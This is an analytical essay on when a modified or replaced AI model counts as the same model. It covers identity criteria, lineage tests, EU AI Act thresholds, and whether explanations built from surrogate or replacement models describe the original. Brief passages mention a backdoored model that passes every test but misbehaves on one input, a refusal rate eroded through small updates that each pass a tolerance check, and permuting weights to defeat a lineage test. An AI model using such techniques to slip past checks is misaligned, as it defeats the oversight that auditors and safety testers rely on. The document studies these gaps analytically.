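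In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much of the literature assumes an answer about identity without a framework for counting models. They propose four levels of analysis, drawing on an analogy with software and on social epistemology, the study of knowledge in groups. Adapters show why levels are needed. If a server holds one Llama file and three adapters and is handling 500 conversations, it is running one base model, three combined models and 500 virtual instances. All of these counts are correct, so anyone who says how many models there are has to specify what they are counting.

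### Whether identity is a convention

Glukhov's main thesis is that model identity is "a convention, not a property". The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers and regulators treat a trained model as an object. They name it, give it version numbers and call a retrained version an update. The EU's AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system".
2. Treating something as an object presupposes a rule for when two cases of it count as the same.
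3. Behavior does not supply the rule, because finite tests leave the function open.
4. Internal structure does not supply it, because many sets of weights compute one function.
5. The rule is therefore something people choose for a purpose, and they should state it.

Glukhov responds to three alternative views. Some engineers hold that two models are the same if their behavior matches within a tolerance. Glukhov replies that someone could modify a model so that it passes every test but does something harmful on one particular input, which is the kind of change high-security users worry about. Others define identity by the weights and representations, and Glukhov answers them by appealing to the permutations and rotations again. A third group would regulate the training process instead of the model, through documentation and audits. Glukhov accepts that this works well in practice, but says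 that someone still has to decide which differences between two training runs matter.

Premise 4 is too weak to support the argument, because it shows only that matching weights are not necessary for sameness, and they may still be sufficient. The reply about process also largely fails to address lineage, since it concerns whether two runs of one recipe produce the same model. Whether one file came from further training of another is a historical fact that doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. People decide by convention how much training a descendant can undergo before it needs a new name.

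Calling identity a convention doesn't make it arbitrary. Once a company defines "same" as giving the same most probable token on a stated list of prompts, two models either meet the definition or don't. Glukhov would accept this, and wants developers to publish such definitions. In one example from Glukhov's paper, a compressed model can match its source's behavior within a set tolerance but differ from it in structure.

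### Identity as trustworthiness

Ferrario disagrees with the common view that artifacts have no proper identity conditions, and proposes some for AI systems. Two systems are the same, as systems of a given kind, if three things match. They must have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial records. They must be subject to the same commitments, which Ferrario calls contracts, for example to keep accuracy above 90%. And they must meet those commitments equally well. In a toy case where only accuracy matters, the level of trustworthiness τ might be

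τ = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9

τ = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9

τ = 0 otherwise

On Ferrario's criteria, two systems can be the same even if they differ internally. Two parcel-sorting machines that run different neural networks are the same "as sorting robots" whenever their levels are equal, though Ferrario says the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept. In another example, a company fine-tunes its chatbot for a second country and adds a user-safety contract. The engineers call the result a new system, while the chief executive calls it another version of the same one. Ferrario's criteria better support the engineers' view.

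Under this criterion, a system can also stop existing without anyone changing it. If customers' habits change and a recommender's accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.85, τ drops from 1 to 0.5 and the earlier system no longer persists, even though its weights are the same. This is odd as an account of objects, but it makes more sense for a hospital asking whether the diagnostic tool it uses today is still the one it approved.

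Ferrario's treatment of repairs doesn't fit the formula well. The criterion for persistence compares τ at two times, so an app that fails and then returns to its old level should count as the original. But Ferrario concludes that a fitness app that engineers overhauled to restore its level did not persist and may fairly be sold as new. Ferrario may also require the system to function continuously between the two times, a condition the formula doesn't state.

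### A network replaced part by part

The Ship of Theseus has a close counterpart in machine learning. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) converted networks into different architectures one layer at a time. After each replacement, they trained the new layers to reproduce the pattern of similarities in the old network's activations, as measured by CKA or a related score. When no old layers remained, they trained the whole new network on the task. They turned ResNet-18, an image classifier built on local filters, into a network of fully connected layers (an MLP). They also replaced the attention layers of GPT-2 with recurrent ones, which process text one token at a time.

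To find out how much came from the old network's learning, they repeated the procedure with an untrained network as the guide. They also trained the new architecture for the same number of steps without a guide. The table gives the results with CKA.

| Conversion | Original | New network, trained guide | New network, untrained guide | New network, no guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to MLP (accuracy, %) | 69.7 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 40.0 |
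| DINOv2 to MLP on image patches (accuracy, %) | 81.0 | 72.6 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| GPT-2 to recurrent network (perplexity, lower is better) | 37.5 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 119.4 |

The replacement procedure improved the first MLP by 22 points with a trained guide and by 21 points with an untrained one. The new parts therefore benefited mostly from the architecture of the old ones. Training the guide mattered more with DINOv2, a larger vision model, where the total gain was much smaller and an untrained guide produced less than half of it. Gradual replacement can appear to transfer a model's knowledge even when most of the benefit comes from something else.

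### The criteria applied to five cases

The next table applies the four criteria to this network and to four kinds of adapted model. "Original" means the model before adaptation or replacement.

| Comparison | Same stored weights? | Same function? | Same lineage? | Same character? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and the combined model with a switchable adapter on | The frozen part matches, the full set doesn't | Usually not | Yes, the combined model descends from the original | Depends on the adapter |
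| Two combined models with different adapters on one base | The frozen part matches, the adapters don't | Usually not | Same pretraining run, but neither descends from the other | Depends on the adapters |
| A separate adapter and its merged version | No | Yes in exact arithmetic, not always after rounding | Yes | Usually, unless rounding removes the adaptation |
| Original and a combined model whose side network does nearly all the work | The original's weights are all there but hardly affect the output | Only if the side network imitates the original | Depends on where the side network came from | Depends on the side network |
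| ResNet-18 and the MLP that replaced it | No | No, their accuracies differ | Yes, if replacing a layer counts as a training step | Doesn't apply to an image classifier |

No row has the same answer in every column. Ferrario's criteria would add a column whose answers depend on the contract. If the contract requires classifying at least 60% of images correctly, ResNet-18 and the MLP both meet it and could count as the same classifier. If it requires 65%, only ResNet-18 meets it.

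The side-network row shows most clearly that comparing stored weights alone is unreliable, since the original file can be complete while another network produces the answers.

Which criterion matters depends on the purpose. Someone who passes on a file needs the stored weights to match. A company enforcing a license needs lineage, because a copier can easily change the weights. A safety test covers only the system that was running, so a good result for the original model does not carry over to a model that combines it with an adapter, even though the original weights are unchanged. Fault reports need both function and lineage. An engineer has to run the combined model to reproduce the fault, and can then switch the adapter off. If the fault remains, it comes from the original model, and may also appear when that model is used with other adapters.

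### Small updates that add up

Requiring two models to compute exactly the same function is too strict for most software, so developers allow a tolerance. They might count a new version as the same model if its score is within ε of the old version's. This relation is not transitive. If the scores of versions A and B differ by at most ε, and so do those of B and C, then the scores of A and C can differ by as much as 2ε. After n updates, the latest version's score can differ from the original's by as much as nε.

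Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and the developer approves an update whenever the refusal rate is within one point of the previous version's. Twenty updates that each lower the rate by one point will all pass, leaving it at 78%. Similarly, someone can turn up an adapter's strength in tiny steps that each pass a check against the previous step, until the combined model can no longer predict ordinary English.

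Comparing every version with the first one prevents this drift, and in the example the second update would fail. But this still doesn't give an equivalence relation, because one version could be a point above the first and another a point below, so that both match the first but not each other. Ferrario instead requires equal levels of τ, and notes that conditions based on distance easily violate transitivity. Equal levels are transitive, but they put accuracies of 0.90 and 0.99 in the same band and 0.899 and 0.901 in different ones.

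Suppose a series of tiny changes turns one model into another that counts as different. If the criterion for sameness is transitive, at least one of those tiny changes must also produce a model that counts as different, because otherwise the first and last models would count as the same. A developer using such a criterion can choose where this cutoff falls, but can't count models as the same after every tiny change and still count them as different after large ones.

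### Testing for lineage

Disputes over copying depend on the models' lineage, and the people best placed to know it may have a reason to lie. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a lineage test for an examiner who can inspect both models' weights. It is meant to catch people who fine-tune a stolen model and release it as original work, and people who falsely claim to own the model from which a successful one descends.

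The examiner starts from the parent's weights θ_P and the suspected child's weights θ_C, and builds a third network with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

where θ₀ is the parent's starting point before its own training. This network is supposed to contain what the child lost or altered. If the child really came from the parent, what the child kept and what it lost should together make up what the parent knew. To check this, the method runs all three networks on probe inputs and compresses their responses into vectors. For image classifiers, the probes are typical images of each class and images near the boundary between two classes. A small trained network then combines the child's vector with the third network's vector, and the score is the cosine similarity between the result and the parent's vector.

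In families of ResNet-18 classifiers, where each generation was a fine-tuned version of the one before, the scores clustered as follows:

| Relation to the tested model | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0–0.20 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, a model matches its direct parent but not its grandparent. This failure of transitivity is useful because it exposes someone who presents a grandparent as the direct parent. A cutoff of 0.3 accepts all four generations as one family, but the score falls with every generation, so a long enough chain of fine-tuning would probably bring a true descendant below 0.3.

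Shang and colleagues also offer a theorem that only true descendants satisfy the underlying condition. Their proof largely assumes this conclusion, since they assert in it that the difference between unrelated models lacks the structure that fine-tuning produces. The measured gap between related and unrelated models is better evidence. The subtraction θ_P − θ_C also depends on matching each weight with its counterpart. A thief could break that match by reordering the hidden units, without changing the function the model computes, and the examiner would have to restore the order before subtracting.

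A separate LoRA adapter needs no lineage test if the original weights are still in place, because anyone with both files can compare them directly. The test becomes useful after a merge or full fine-tuning.

### When a modified model has a new provider in EU law

The European Union has had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because its AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Recital 97, such models may be "further modified or fine-tuned into new models". The Commission's guidance of July 2025 covers when modifying a model makes someone a provider. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, describes the central test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

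The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional cases. According to *EU AI Act unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

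Training an ordinary adapter uses far less compute than this threshold. If a base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token, the threshold would be 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 30 million tokens would use two-millionths of the original compute.

The same training can have different legal results depending on who does it. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The threshold applies only to downstream companies, and their duties as providers cover only the modification. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it would be a strange account of when two models are the same. It is an example of what Glukhov means by a convention.

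Compute can understate how much a model has changed. The rank-one adapter that led a Qwen model to give bad advice on unrelated subjects used a tiny fraction of the original training compute. A regulator would have to catch a case like that through the central test of capabilities and risk. The rule of thumb also allows changes to accumulate when it is applied to each modifier separately. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the original compute, and add 90% in total without any of them exceeding the threshold.

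Some duties depend on how a model is used, so they can change without any change to the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a low-risk purpose and then repurposed for a high-risk one.

Regulators could instead measure the change in behavior directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine this option in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research service that does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. They consider comparing the models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, as well as using proxies such as compute and data. Comparing profiles can give a very different result from comparing individual answers. If two models each score 80 out of 100 but miss entirely different questions, one is right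 and the other wrong on 40 questions.

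## Does an explanation of a changed model explain the original?

Some methods for explaining a neural network first change it. Suppose a hospital has a classifier that labels X-rays as normal or abnormal, and wants to know which parts of an image lead it to choose "abnormal". The classifier outputs only a label, so a developer trains it further until it also outputs a map of the important regions. That training may also change how the network classifies images, so the map may not explain the original classifier.

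With f for the original model and f′ for the changed one, the argument is:

1. We want an explanation of f.
2. Training f to explain its own answers turns it into f′.
3. f′ differs from f in ways that matter to the explanation.
4. The explanation describes f′.
5. Therefore we have explained f′, and not f.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this problem "Theseus's Paradox" in *Gnothi Seauton*. They write that after full fine-tuning, "we won't be sure if we are explaining the very same model anymore". Their method, AutoGnothi, freezes f and trains a side network to produce the explanations, so the second premise is false of the network that makes the predictions. Whether the method also avoids the conclusion depends on what the side network learns to explain.

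### Shapley values

AutoGnothi's explanations are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features of the input, such as patches of an image, and the winnings are the model's score for some class. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that feature joins the ones already visible. If there are d features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are visible, then

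φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

Suppose an image has three patches, which show a dog's face, its collar and its tail.

| Visible patches | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Face | 0.75 |
| Collar | 0.75 |
| Tail | 0.65 |
| Face and collar | 0.75 |
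| Face and tail | 0.90 |
| Collar and tail | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The face adds 0.25 when nothing else is visible, 0 when the collar is, 0.25 when the tail is and 0 when both are. The formula gives these four cases weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

φ(face) = 0.25/3 + 0 + 0.25/6 + 0 = 0.125

The same calculation gives 0.125 for the collar and 0.15 for the tail. The three values add up to 0.4, which is the rise in the score from 0.5 with nothing visible to 0.9 with everything visible. Shapley values always add up in this way, and a feature that never changes the score gets zero. (The formula printed in *Gnothi Seauton* multiplies by C(d − 1, |S|) where it should divide, which would double the total here. This is probably a misprint, since the training procedure uses the correct weights.)

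Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for a vision transformer, a network that typically divides an image into 196 patches, which form about 10⁵⁹ sets. Sampling some of the sets is possible but slow. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that a standard sampling method needed more than 100,000 runs of the model for its estimates to converge for one image.

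They instead trained an explainer, a second network that outputs all 196 values at once. The training method comes from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, and it does not need any correct Shapley values to learn from. It repeatedly picks a set S at random and penalizes the explainer by

( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )²

where the sum covers the features in S and ∅ is the empty set. If the method picks sets of different sizes with the right frequencies, and forces the values to add up correctly, the penalty is lowest on average when the explainer outputs the exact Shapley values. Covert and colleagues call their version ViT Shapley, and found it about as accurate as 120,000 runs of the model with the sampling method.

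### Why the method needs a surrogate

Every step uses v(S), the score when some patches are missing, but most classifiers expect a complete image. Covert and colleagues could make a vision transformer ignore patches by blocking attention to them. This worked well while less than a quarter of the patches were missing. When more were missing, the inputs looked less and less like the training images, and the predictions became unreliable.

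They therefore fine-tuned a copy of the classifier to cope with missing patches. This copy, g, is the surrogate. It receives a partly hidden image, x_S, and learns to reproduce the answer that f gives to the whole image, x, by minimizing the average of

KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) )

The best possible surrogate outputs

g(x_S) = E[ f(x) | x_S ]

which is the average of f's answers over all images that share the visible patches.

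The scores in the dog example could come from an ideal surrogate for this classifier:

f = 0.1 + 0.5 × (face present) + 0.3 × (tail present)

Suppose that half of the images in the dataset show a face, that a collar appears exactly when a face does, and that half of the images show a tail, independently of faces and collars. When only the collar is visible, it implies a face, so the surrogate outputs 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.75. The collar therefore gets the same Shapley value as the face, even though the classifier f ignores collars.

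Other definitions of a missing feature avoid this. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists some common ones, including setting the feature to a fixed value and averaging over values from a background dataset. For an image with all three parts, the choice changes the explanation considerably:

| Treatment of hidden patches | Face | Collar | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to "absent" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
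| Filled in from randomly chosen images | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Inferred from the visible patches (ideal surrogate) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.15 |

The first two rows rank the face highest, and the third ranks the tail highest. Each ranking is correct, but for a different question. Jethani and colleagues say the surrogate's values show the model's dependence on the information in a feature rather than its algebraic dependence on the feature. Someone who wants to know where in the image the evidence for "dog" lies may prefer the surrogate's values. But those values would mislead someone who wants to know whether erasing the collar would change the classifier's answer, because it would not.

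### How AutoGnothi works

ViT Shapley uses three full-size networks: the original classifier f, the surrogate and the explainer. The classifier still makes the predictions, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. AutoGnothi therefore improves on ViT Shapley by using fewer computing resources, not by preserving f better.

The savings come from ladder side-tuning, in which a narrow side network takes the frozen backbone's activations as input and sends nothing back. Wang and colleagues train the side network in two stages. First, it learns to act as the surrogate by predicting f's output for a whole image from the backbone's activations on a partly hidden version. They then replace the side network's output layer and train the network to produce Shapley values for this surrogate. In the finished system, one pass through the backbone gives f's usual prediction, and the side network produces the explanation.

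For a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, the explainer had 2.4 million trainable parameters, compared with 105 million for ViT Shapley. Producing a prediction and an explanation together took 53 milliseconds instead of 95.

The team measured the quality of the explanations with two common scores. Insertion reveals the patches in order of their supposed importance, starting with the most important, and averages the probability of the correct class as it does so, so a higher score is better. Deletion hides the patches in the same order, so a lower score is better. The table gives results on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten categories.

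| Explanation method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.984 | 0.812 |
| AutoGnothi | 0.987 | 0.795 |

The team also tested smaller and larger vision transformers, two other image datasets, and a BERT model that classifies Yelp reviews. AutoGnothi had a better deletion score than the full-size explainer on all seven combinations of model and dataset, but a better insertion score only on the combination in the table. The insertion differences were all below 0.004. The side network explained the model roughly as well as the full-size explainer, with about 2% as many trained parameters.

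### Two versions without a side network

Wang and colleagues also tried two simpler designs on the same classifier. Froyo freezes the whole classifier and trains only a new output head that produces explanations. Duo trains the classifier and the explanation head together, so every weight can change.

| Design | Prediction accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froyo (frozen classifier, new head) | Unchanged | Worse by 0.038 | Worse by 0.141 |
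| Duo (joint training) | Down 4.0% | Worse by 0.041 | Worse by 0.142 |

Duo is a clear case of the paradox. If accuracy falls by 4%, the new model must answer differently from the original on at least about 4% of the test images. Wang and colleagues found that the gradients for prediction and for explanation pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions. The second and third premises hold for Duo, and we can't simply treat an explanation of the trained model as an explanation of f.

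Froyo left f's predictions unchanged, but its explanations were almost exactly as bad as Duo's. If the differences are relative to AutoGnothi's scores, both designs scored slightly below a random order on insertion and barely better than random on deletion. Freezing the classifier protects its predictions, but good explanations also need enough trainable capacity, which the side network supplies. Similarly, Covert and colleagues found that their separate explainer had a lower loss when they trained all of its layers than when they froze the inherited ones.

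### What AutoGnothi's explanations describe

AutoGnothi leaves the original model f intact, both as a stored file and as the running network that makes the predictions. But the side network learned the Shapley values of the surrogate g, which is itself a combined model, with trained parts on top of f's frozen backbone.

The difference can matter even when no patches are hidden. Training forces the explainer's values to add up to

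g(whole image) − g(nothing visible)

If f gives a picture a score of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.8, the explanation accounts for the 0.8. Users would see f's prediction next to a breakdown of the surrogate's score.

The published accuracies suggest that the surrogate sometimes gives different answers from f, since a surrogate that really is more accurate than f can't always agree with it. On the Yelp reviews, the original BERT classifier was right 90.1% of the time. AutoGnothi's surrogate, which was trained to imitate that classifier and had to work from partly hidden reviews, was right 92.8% of the time, and ViT Shapley's surrogate was right 94.9% of the time. Some of this difference could be noise, because AutoGnothi validated its text models on random samples of 256 reviews.

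The insertion and deletion scores would not reveal this problem, because those tests, like the training, use the surrogate to make predictions on partly hidden inputs. This is sensible, since f is unreliable on such inputs, but it means the scores measure how well an explanation fits the surrogate rather than f.

It is possible to do without a surrogate. Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Explain*, train an explainer to find a mask m that hides as much of an image as possible without changing the prediction. The masked image is

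x ∘ m + z(1 − m)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and z is a trained filler value that replaces whatever the mask hides. The original classifier stays frozen and processes these masked images itself, so the explanation does concern f. The cost is that f has to respond to images with large filled-in areas, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A researcher has to choose between f's own behavior on strange inputs and the behavior of a substitute that has learned to handle them.

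### The guarantee for the surrogate

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem as a guarantee that the surrogate comes to agree with f. If L₀ is the surrogate's loss before training, L* the lowest loss it can reach, α the step size and t the number of steps, the theorem states that

average KL( f(x) ‖ g(x_S) ) ≤ (1/2μ) (1 − μα)ᵗ (L₀ − L*)

where μ is a positive number that describes the curvature of the loss. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as t grows. So, according to the theorem, a surrogate that trains for long enough will answer every partly hidden image just as f answers the whole one.

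This is impossible whenever the hidden patches contain information that f uses and the visible patches lack. In the dog example, f gives a score of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the image. With every patch hidden, the surrogate has to give all the images the same score, and 0.5 minimizes the average divergence. That minimum is 0.19, and training cannot reduce it further.

The error is in the last step of the proof. The quantity on the left of the theorem is the surrogate's own loss. The standard result that the proof relies on limits how far the loss after t steps, L_t, can be above its minimum:

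L_t − L* ≤ (1 − μα)ᵗ (L₀ − L*)

The proof then drops the L* on the left. Keeping it gives

L_t ≤ L* + (1 − μα)ᵗ (L₀ − L*)

The corrected theorem guarantees only that the surrogate will approach the best result its design allows. It also doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a side-tuned surrogate can perform comparably to a fully trained one, because L* may be higher for a small side network than for a full-size copy.

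Even the corrected version requires the loss to be strongly convex in the weights, meaning it curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. Networks with hidden units don't generally satisfy this. Reordering the units changes the weights but not the function, so the loss usually has many equally low points.

A second theorem, adapted from Covert and colleagues, concerns the explainer and handles the minimum correctly. It states that

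average error ≤ √( 2H (L_exp − L*_exp) )

where L_exp is the explainer's loss, L*_exp is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have, and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1). For 196 patches, 2H is about 11.7. If the loss is 0.0001 above its minimum, the error, taken as the length of the vector of all 196 errors, averages at most 0.034. But this is the distance from the surrogate's Shapley values. A perfect explainer would explain the surrogate perfectly.

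The measured results don't depend on either theorem, so none of this undermines them. But it does mean the claim that AutoGnothi explains f has to be supported by measurements.

### Whether matching outputs are enough

The third premise is that f′ differs from f in ways that matter, and which differences matter depends on the kind of explanation. A model's Shapley values depend only on its scores v(S), where S is the set of visible features. If f′ and f give the same score for every S, they have the same Shapley values, even if their internal computations differ.

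Two models can give similar scores and still have quite different Shapley values. If their scores differ by at most ε for every set of patches, each Shapley value can differ by up to 2ε, because it is an average of differences between two scores. The values for 196 patches add up to at most 1, so their average is at most about 0.005. With ε = 0.01, the error on a single patch could be as large as 0.02, about four times that average.

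Other explanations make claims about how a model reaches its answers, and for these, matching outputs are not enough. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes this point about COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can imitate COMPAS by using race even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history. Race may be like the collar, which was informative about the classifier's answer but played no part in producing it.

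Rudin also claims more generally that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the original would equal it, and nobody would need the original. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "the classifier ignores collars" is true of f but leaves out nearly everything else about it. Rudin's claim is stronger against explanations that consist of a substitute model. Rudin points out that if such a model is correct 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong 10% of the time. The true figure could be higher, since the two models can reach the same answer from different features.

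Rudin suggests calling these substitutes "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for such decisions without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. Such a model needs no substitute f′ to explain it. No comparable set of rules does what a large language model does, so researchers who study those models still need substitutes.

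### Replacement models in language models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deliberately study a substitute for a language model and measure how far it can be trusted. They wanted to trace the steps by which the model produces its next token, but its hidden units are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. They therefore trained a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward layers. The transcoder has up to 30 million features, few of which are active at once, and many of them correspond to recognizable concepts. Replacing the feedforward layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

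For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement and the original had the same most probable next token on 50% of test prompts. The team had left out easy prompts by selecting only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, but a replacement that differs from the original on half of them is still a poor guide to it.

The researchers improved the match by building a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt. It copies the original's attention patterns and adds a correction that makes every activation match. The outputs then match exactly, but they warn that the two models may still work differently. For example, suppose the original computes x², the replacement computes 2x, and the input is 3. The replacement gives 6 instead of 9, so we add a fixed correction of 3. Both now give 9, but if we change the input to 4, the original gives 16 and the corrected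 replacement gives 11.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their method by suppressing features and comparing the effects on other features with the influence that the replacement model had predicted. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72. When they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. They therefore treat the circuits they find as hypotheses that experiments on the original model have to confirm.

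*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism. The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately. The training data often repeat one input, which begins (1, 1, 1) and is zero everywhere else. Because training rewards the transcoder for using few features, it can learn a single feature, absent from the original network, that activates on this input and outputs the whole answer.

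The two mechanisms agree on the repeated input but respond differently when it changes. Suppose the memorizing feature outputs (a, a, a), where a is the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, and no other feature is active. For (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.5, the original gives (0.5, 1, 1), while the transcoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because each of its outputs depends on all three inputs rather than on one, as in the original.

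Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the original's Jacobian, the table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. This removed the memorizing feature in the toy example. Olah presents the result as preliminary and notes that a transcoder might learn to manipulate the measure.

The design of cross-layer transcoders may cause another kind of mismatch. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examined a small logical network with known workings and found that these transcoders can represent a process with several successive steps as a sum of one-step processes. The behavior still matches the network's, but the explanation omits the intermediate steps.

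Testing on unfamiliar inputs would catch some but not all of these errors. In a forum discussion of that work, Lange pointed out that two models could both multiply any two numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method children learn in school. Either model could be used to predict the other's answers, but knowing how the second works wouldn't help someone repair the first by editing its weights, because the steps of the school method don't exist in the first model.

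### When the judge is also a changed model

Tests of explanations can have the same problem. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), researchers check whether an explanation has found the important parts of each image by removing those parts, retraining the model on the altered images and measuring how far its accuracy falls. Retraining lets the model get used to damaged images, but the accuracy measured is that of a new model.

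The new model can also learn to use cues that the original never used. If an explanation correctly identifies every patch that shows a dog, removing those patches leaves a dog-shaped hole. A model trained on such images can learn to recognize the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the explanation appears to have failed.

Covert and colleagues ran four versions of this test on ViT Shapley and rival methods. The explanations were the same in all four, but their ranking depended on which model was used to evaluate them. Accuracy fell faster for ViT Shapley than for the rivals when the evaluation used the surrogate or a separate model trained on partly hidden images. Several rivals did better under ordinary remove-and-retrain. The team suspected that the positions of the missing patches were revealing the answer, so they retrained a version of the model that receives no information about where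 each patch belongs. ViT Shapley then did better than the rivals again when only a few patches were missing.

### Replies to the argument

One reply rejects the first premise. Sometimes nobody needs an explanation of f, because f′ will replace it. In *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) keep a trained image classifier's encoder, the part that turns an image into a vector, and discard the part that turns the vector into a label. They group the training images of each category into clusters and store the center of each cluster as a prototype. A new image gets the category of the nearest prototype, and the training images closest to that prototype serve as the explanation. They call the result "another model", even though its encoder is unchanged.

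Explaining the changed model is enough as long as that is the model people use. Gautam and colleagues expect its explanations to resemble the original's because the two models share an encoder, but they note that earlier work had mostly not measured such differences. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* goes further and treats changing a model to fit its self-description as a possible goal. That could make the model easier to oversee, but readers would then learn little from the description about how the model worked before the change.

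A different reply is that the ideal surrogate, E[ f(x) | x_S ], is fully determined by f and the distribution of images, so its Shapley values are facts about f in that setting. On this view, we learn about f by examining the surrogate, just as a doctor learns a patient's temperature by reading a thermometer.

This reply largely succeeds for an ideal surrogate, but the explanation then depends on the data as well as the model. If collars started to appear at random, the collar's Shapley value would fall to zero even if f stayed the same. For a trained surrogate, the reply also depends on how accurate the estimate is. Accuracy is hard to check on partly hidden images, because computing the correct average would require filling in the hidden parts in many realistic ways.

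The argument is also incomplete, because an explanation that describes f′ can describe f too. Showing that it does requires experiments on f. For AutoGnothi, a developer could start by comparing f with the surrogate on complete images, which takes very little computation. The developer could then swap the few patches that have the highest Shapley values for patches from other images and run f on the result. In the dog example, replacing the collar would not change f's score, so the test would show that f doesn't use the collar, whatever its Shapley value.

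## Language models trained to explain themselves or each other

Developers can ask a language model what a network is hiding or why the network gave an answer. Models often get such questions wrong, so researchers have used LoRA to train them to do better. The trained matrices can be in a separate copy of the model, loaded into the described model only while it reports on itself, or always active. Where and when the matrices are active determines which model the explanation describes and whether that model has changed.

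### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of models to answer questions about activations. The model under study, called the target, processes a text as usual while software records its activations at one layer. The oracle is a copy of the same model with a LoRA adapter. It receives a question, such as whether the text is positive, along with several placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds one recorded vector v to the oracle's own running vector h, early in the network:

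h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Here ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activations but not their length.

The oracle describes the target model, and none of the oracle's computation feeds back into it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that the two models share all their weights except their adapters and that the target doesn't change. This is true of both the target's stored weights and the model as it runs. Any error in the description comes from the recording of the target's activations or from the oracle.

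Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples, all with activations from the original model. The tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions and predicting the text before or after a passage. The oracles could then interpret activations from fine-tuned versions not used in their training. One test used versions of Gemma trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

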